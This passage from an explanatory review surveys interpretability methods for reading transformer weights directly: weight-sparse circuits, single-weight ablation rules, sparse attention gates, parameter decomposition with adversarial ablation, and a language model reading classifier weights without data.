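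Tracing the bracket circuit from its weights alone would be much harder than tracing the string circuit. Its 6 channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components that the simplified account omits add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think progress would probably require data from the task. They say the same, more tentatively, about a circuit that tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. The finished string circuit is easy to read, but they found it by pruning on examples.

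Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. The group has not yet kept the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and thinks such models are unlikely ever to match frontier models. As a possible workaround, the group trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps ("bridges") between their activations. Changing the sparse model's channel for quote type and carrying the change across the bridge made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

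### Testing one weight at a time

A circuit includes only the weights that matter for a chosen task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many of a model's weights have a simple role across its whole training distribution. They sampled nonzero weights from MLP layers, set each one to zero, and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. They then gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

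To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule holds. Let $L_0$ be the intact model's loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where rule $f$ holds. The recovery is

$$\frac{L_\varnothing - L_f}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

If the loss is 2.000 with the weight intact, 2.010 with it removed and 2.001 with it restored only where the rule holds, the rule recovers 90 per cent of the weight's effect. Restoring the weight only where the rule does not hold should recover almost nothing. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75 per cent, its opposite recovers at most 25 per cent, and it holds at no more than half of all positions. For one weight, the "import" or "from" rule recovered 100 per cent and its opposite recovered 0 per cent.

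A rule can also fit chance patterns in the text it came from, so they tested each rule again on new text. For the strictest measure, they used ten more samples and counted a weight only if its average score was reliably high.

| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | On new text | Robustly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
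| Dense model, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense), general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models share an architecture, so the gap between them is the best evidence that sparsity itself helps. Weights in dense models tend to have smaller effects, which are harder to measure, but the sparse models did better even among weights with effects of similar size. The ranking of the four models is more reliable than their exact pass rates. When a different language model wrote the rules, the pass rates shifted by up to about 30 percentage points, but the ranking stayed the same.

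Even in the sparse models, at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of them may have roles that the rules couldn't express, since most rules involved only one or two neighbouring tokens. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also stress that a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. Their method works entirely by ablation on text and doesn't require knowing the weight's value or which units it connects. It shows that single weights in sparse models often have a definite role, which is a condition for reading them, but doesn't provide a way to do so.

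### Sparse attention in existing models

Further training can also simplify an existing model. The method of Draye and colleagues, which left GPT-2 with 0.22 per cent of its attention connections, puts a gate between every pair of token positions in each attention head. The gate opens with probability $\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)$, where $q_i$ is a query, $k_j$ is a key, and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. A closed gate blocks all information from position $j$ to position $i$ in that head. Training closes as many gates as possible while holding the model's loss near a chosen target.

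The method also worked on OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, which kept 0.44 per cent of its connections while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. In GPT-2, researchers needed 61 heads to explain 90 per cent of the original model's ability to copy a string of letters, and 9 in the sparse version. Attribution graphs also became simpler. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the effect from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

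These gains concern attention patterns on particular prompts. The weight matrices stay dense, and Draye and colleagues found their circuits with patching and attribution graphs. Positions also still compete for attention, because the model applies softmax to all the scores before it closes any gates. A blocked position still takes its share of the attention but contributes nothing. Sparse attention therefore makes data-dependent evidence clearer and easier to gather, but leaves the weights about as hard to read as before.

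### Splitting the weights into pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues kept their 67-million-parameter model as it was and looked for better units inside its weight matrices. They write each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, which they call subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_cv_c^T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Wx \approx \sum_c u_c\,(v_c\cdot x).$$

Each piece reads the input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition. An extra term holds the remainder, so the pieces and this term add up exactly to the original weights.

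There are endless ways to split a matrix like this, and most would mean nothing. The researchers want a split in which the model needs few pieces on any one input. A separate network learns to estimate how important each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. If the estimate is 0, removing all or part of the piece, in any combination with other unneeded pieces, must not change the output.

Removing all the unneeded pieces together would be a much weaker test than removing them in every combination. Suppose piece A adds 2 to a logit and piece B subtracts 2. Removing both changes nothing, so they look unneeded, but removing only B raises the logit by 2. Under the stricter test, both count as needed. Nobody can try every combination, so training removes random amounts of the unneeded pieces and also uses an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging combination of removals.

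The method split 24 matrices into about 10,000 pieces that the model uses, with an average of 205 needed at each token. It didn't split the embedding and unembedding matrices. Giving the method more pieces hardly changed how many it used, whereas transcoders kept dividing their features more finely as they grew. This is encouraging, since the number of real mechanisms in a model shouldn't depend on the size of the dictionary used to describe them.

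The description still loses a lot of performance. The original model's loss is 2.71, and it rises to 2.84 when the researchers remove random amounts of the unneeded pieces. The original model reached that level after about 27 per cent of its training compute. With only the needed pieces left, the loss is between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff for "needed". The adversary does far more harm, moving the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is not robust to a search that long, though they doubt that complete robustness would be desirable.

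### Attention that no single head contains

The query matrices of all the heads in a layer form one large matrix, so a piece of it can span several heads, and most pieces did. Layer 1 of the model has what looks like an ordinary previous-token head. The decomposition produced one query piece and one key piece that are needed on nearly every token and also have substantial weights in other heads. Multiplying the two pieces shows how strongly they interact at each distance between tokens, and in several heads the interaction was strongest at short distances. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query pieces made little difference.

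The weight and ablation results agree here, which is good evidence that the previous-token "head" is only part of a mechanism that several heads share. The weight calculation was nearly independent of data. It needed only one fact from running the model, which was whether each piece's activation is usually positive or negative. Without that fact, the product would have the right size but an uncertain sign.

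### A graph is not the computation

To study whole behaviours, Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs between pieces, but they warn that explaining an attribution graph is not the same as explaining the computation. In their example of closing brackets, the model predicts ">" after "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. A graph with 14 pieces makes the same prediction if everything else is switched off, but it fails completely when an adversary chooses which of the other pieces stay on.

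A graph that withstood the adversary was far more complicated. Removing this graph's layer-1 attention pieces from the original model cut the probability of ">" to 0.015, so the prediction depends on them. When the researchers removed the same pieces from the graph, with everything they considered unneeded switched off, the probability stayed near 1. With the adversary active, it fell to 0.021, close to the original model's result. A graph can therefore give the right output on its own prompt and still misrepresent what that output depends on.

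Graphs that connect pieces of the model's actual weights avoid the mismatch between a transcoder and the layer it replaces. But anyone who prunes such a graph for a single prompt still has to decide how to treat everything outside the pruned graph.

### What the emoticon edit tested

The hand edit that turned emoticons into shocked faces is simple in these terms. Six pieces in one MLP matrix respond to the first character of an emoticon. The researchers chose one, kept the direction $v$ that it reads, and replaced the direction $u$ that it writes with a new direction $u'$:

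$$W' = W + (u'-u)\,v^T.$$

They pointed $u'$ *away* from the letter "o" in the unembedding, because $v\cdot x$ is negative on emoticons and the two minus signs cancel.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the same matrix using LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The hand edit is therefore competitive only when examples are scarce. The researchers describe the experiment as very preliminary.

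The edit tests only part of the researchers' understanding of the piece. It worked because the piece fires on emoticons and rarely on anything else, which confirms the account of what the piece reads. But the researchers overwrote what the piece writes, so their success isn't evidence that they understood its original output. Passing the weight-editing test of 2020 would require more, such as predicting which faces the model would choose after a small change to the original $u$.

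Bushnaq and colleagues list other weaknesses. They aren't confident that they chose the best way to penalize complexity in the pieces. In some decompositions, a piece seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when its activation was positive and another when it was negative. Their automatic labels also didn't show that certain pieces respond to a token's position rather than its meaning.

### Size, cost and data

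| Approach | Largest language model | Main cost | What still comes from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights between transcoder features | Gemma-2-2B, about 2 billion parameters | Training a substitute for each MLP layer | The transcoder, and the check for meaningless weights |
| Bilinear MLPs | 16 layers | Building a new model, with slightly worse loss on the same data | Output features in deeper models |
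| Weight-sparse training | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | The pruning and most labels |
| Sparse attention | OLMo-7B | Further training, with a small rise in loss | The circuits themselves |
| Parameter decomposition | 67 million parameters | Training the pieces, which then reproduce the model imperfectly | The split into pieces, their labels and the graphs |

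The approaches that have been applied to the largest models reveal the least about the original weights. Transcoders replace the MLP weights, and sparse attention changes which connections the model uses without making its matrices simpler. Weight-sparse training produces the most readable circuits, but the resulting models are weak for the compute they use. Parameter decomposition is the only approach here that explains an existing model through its own weights, and nobody has yet shown that it works on a model even as large as GPT-2 small.

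All these methods use data somewhere, usually to decide what the units mean. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested whether a language model could read weights without data. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of small image classifiers as plain text, with no way to run them. The experiment followed a report by Takehi and colleagues that GPT-6 Astra could tell from a small network's weights which game the network had learned to play.

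One of Ahmed's networks sorted photographs into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. Claude correctly noticed that the output weights divide the classes into a group of four and a group of six. When Ahmed reordered the outputs, Claude still found the group of four but named the classes in the dataset's usual order, so the names were wrong. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57 per cent accuracy for one trained on animal photographs. The weights contained the grouping but not the names, which Claude seems to have supplied from memory. Most of these results come from single runs, and Ahmed didn't test GPT-6 Astra or repeat the game experiment.
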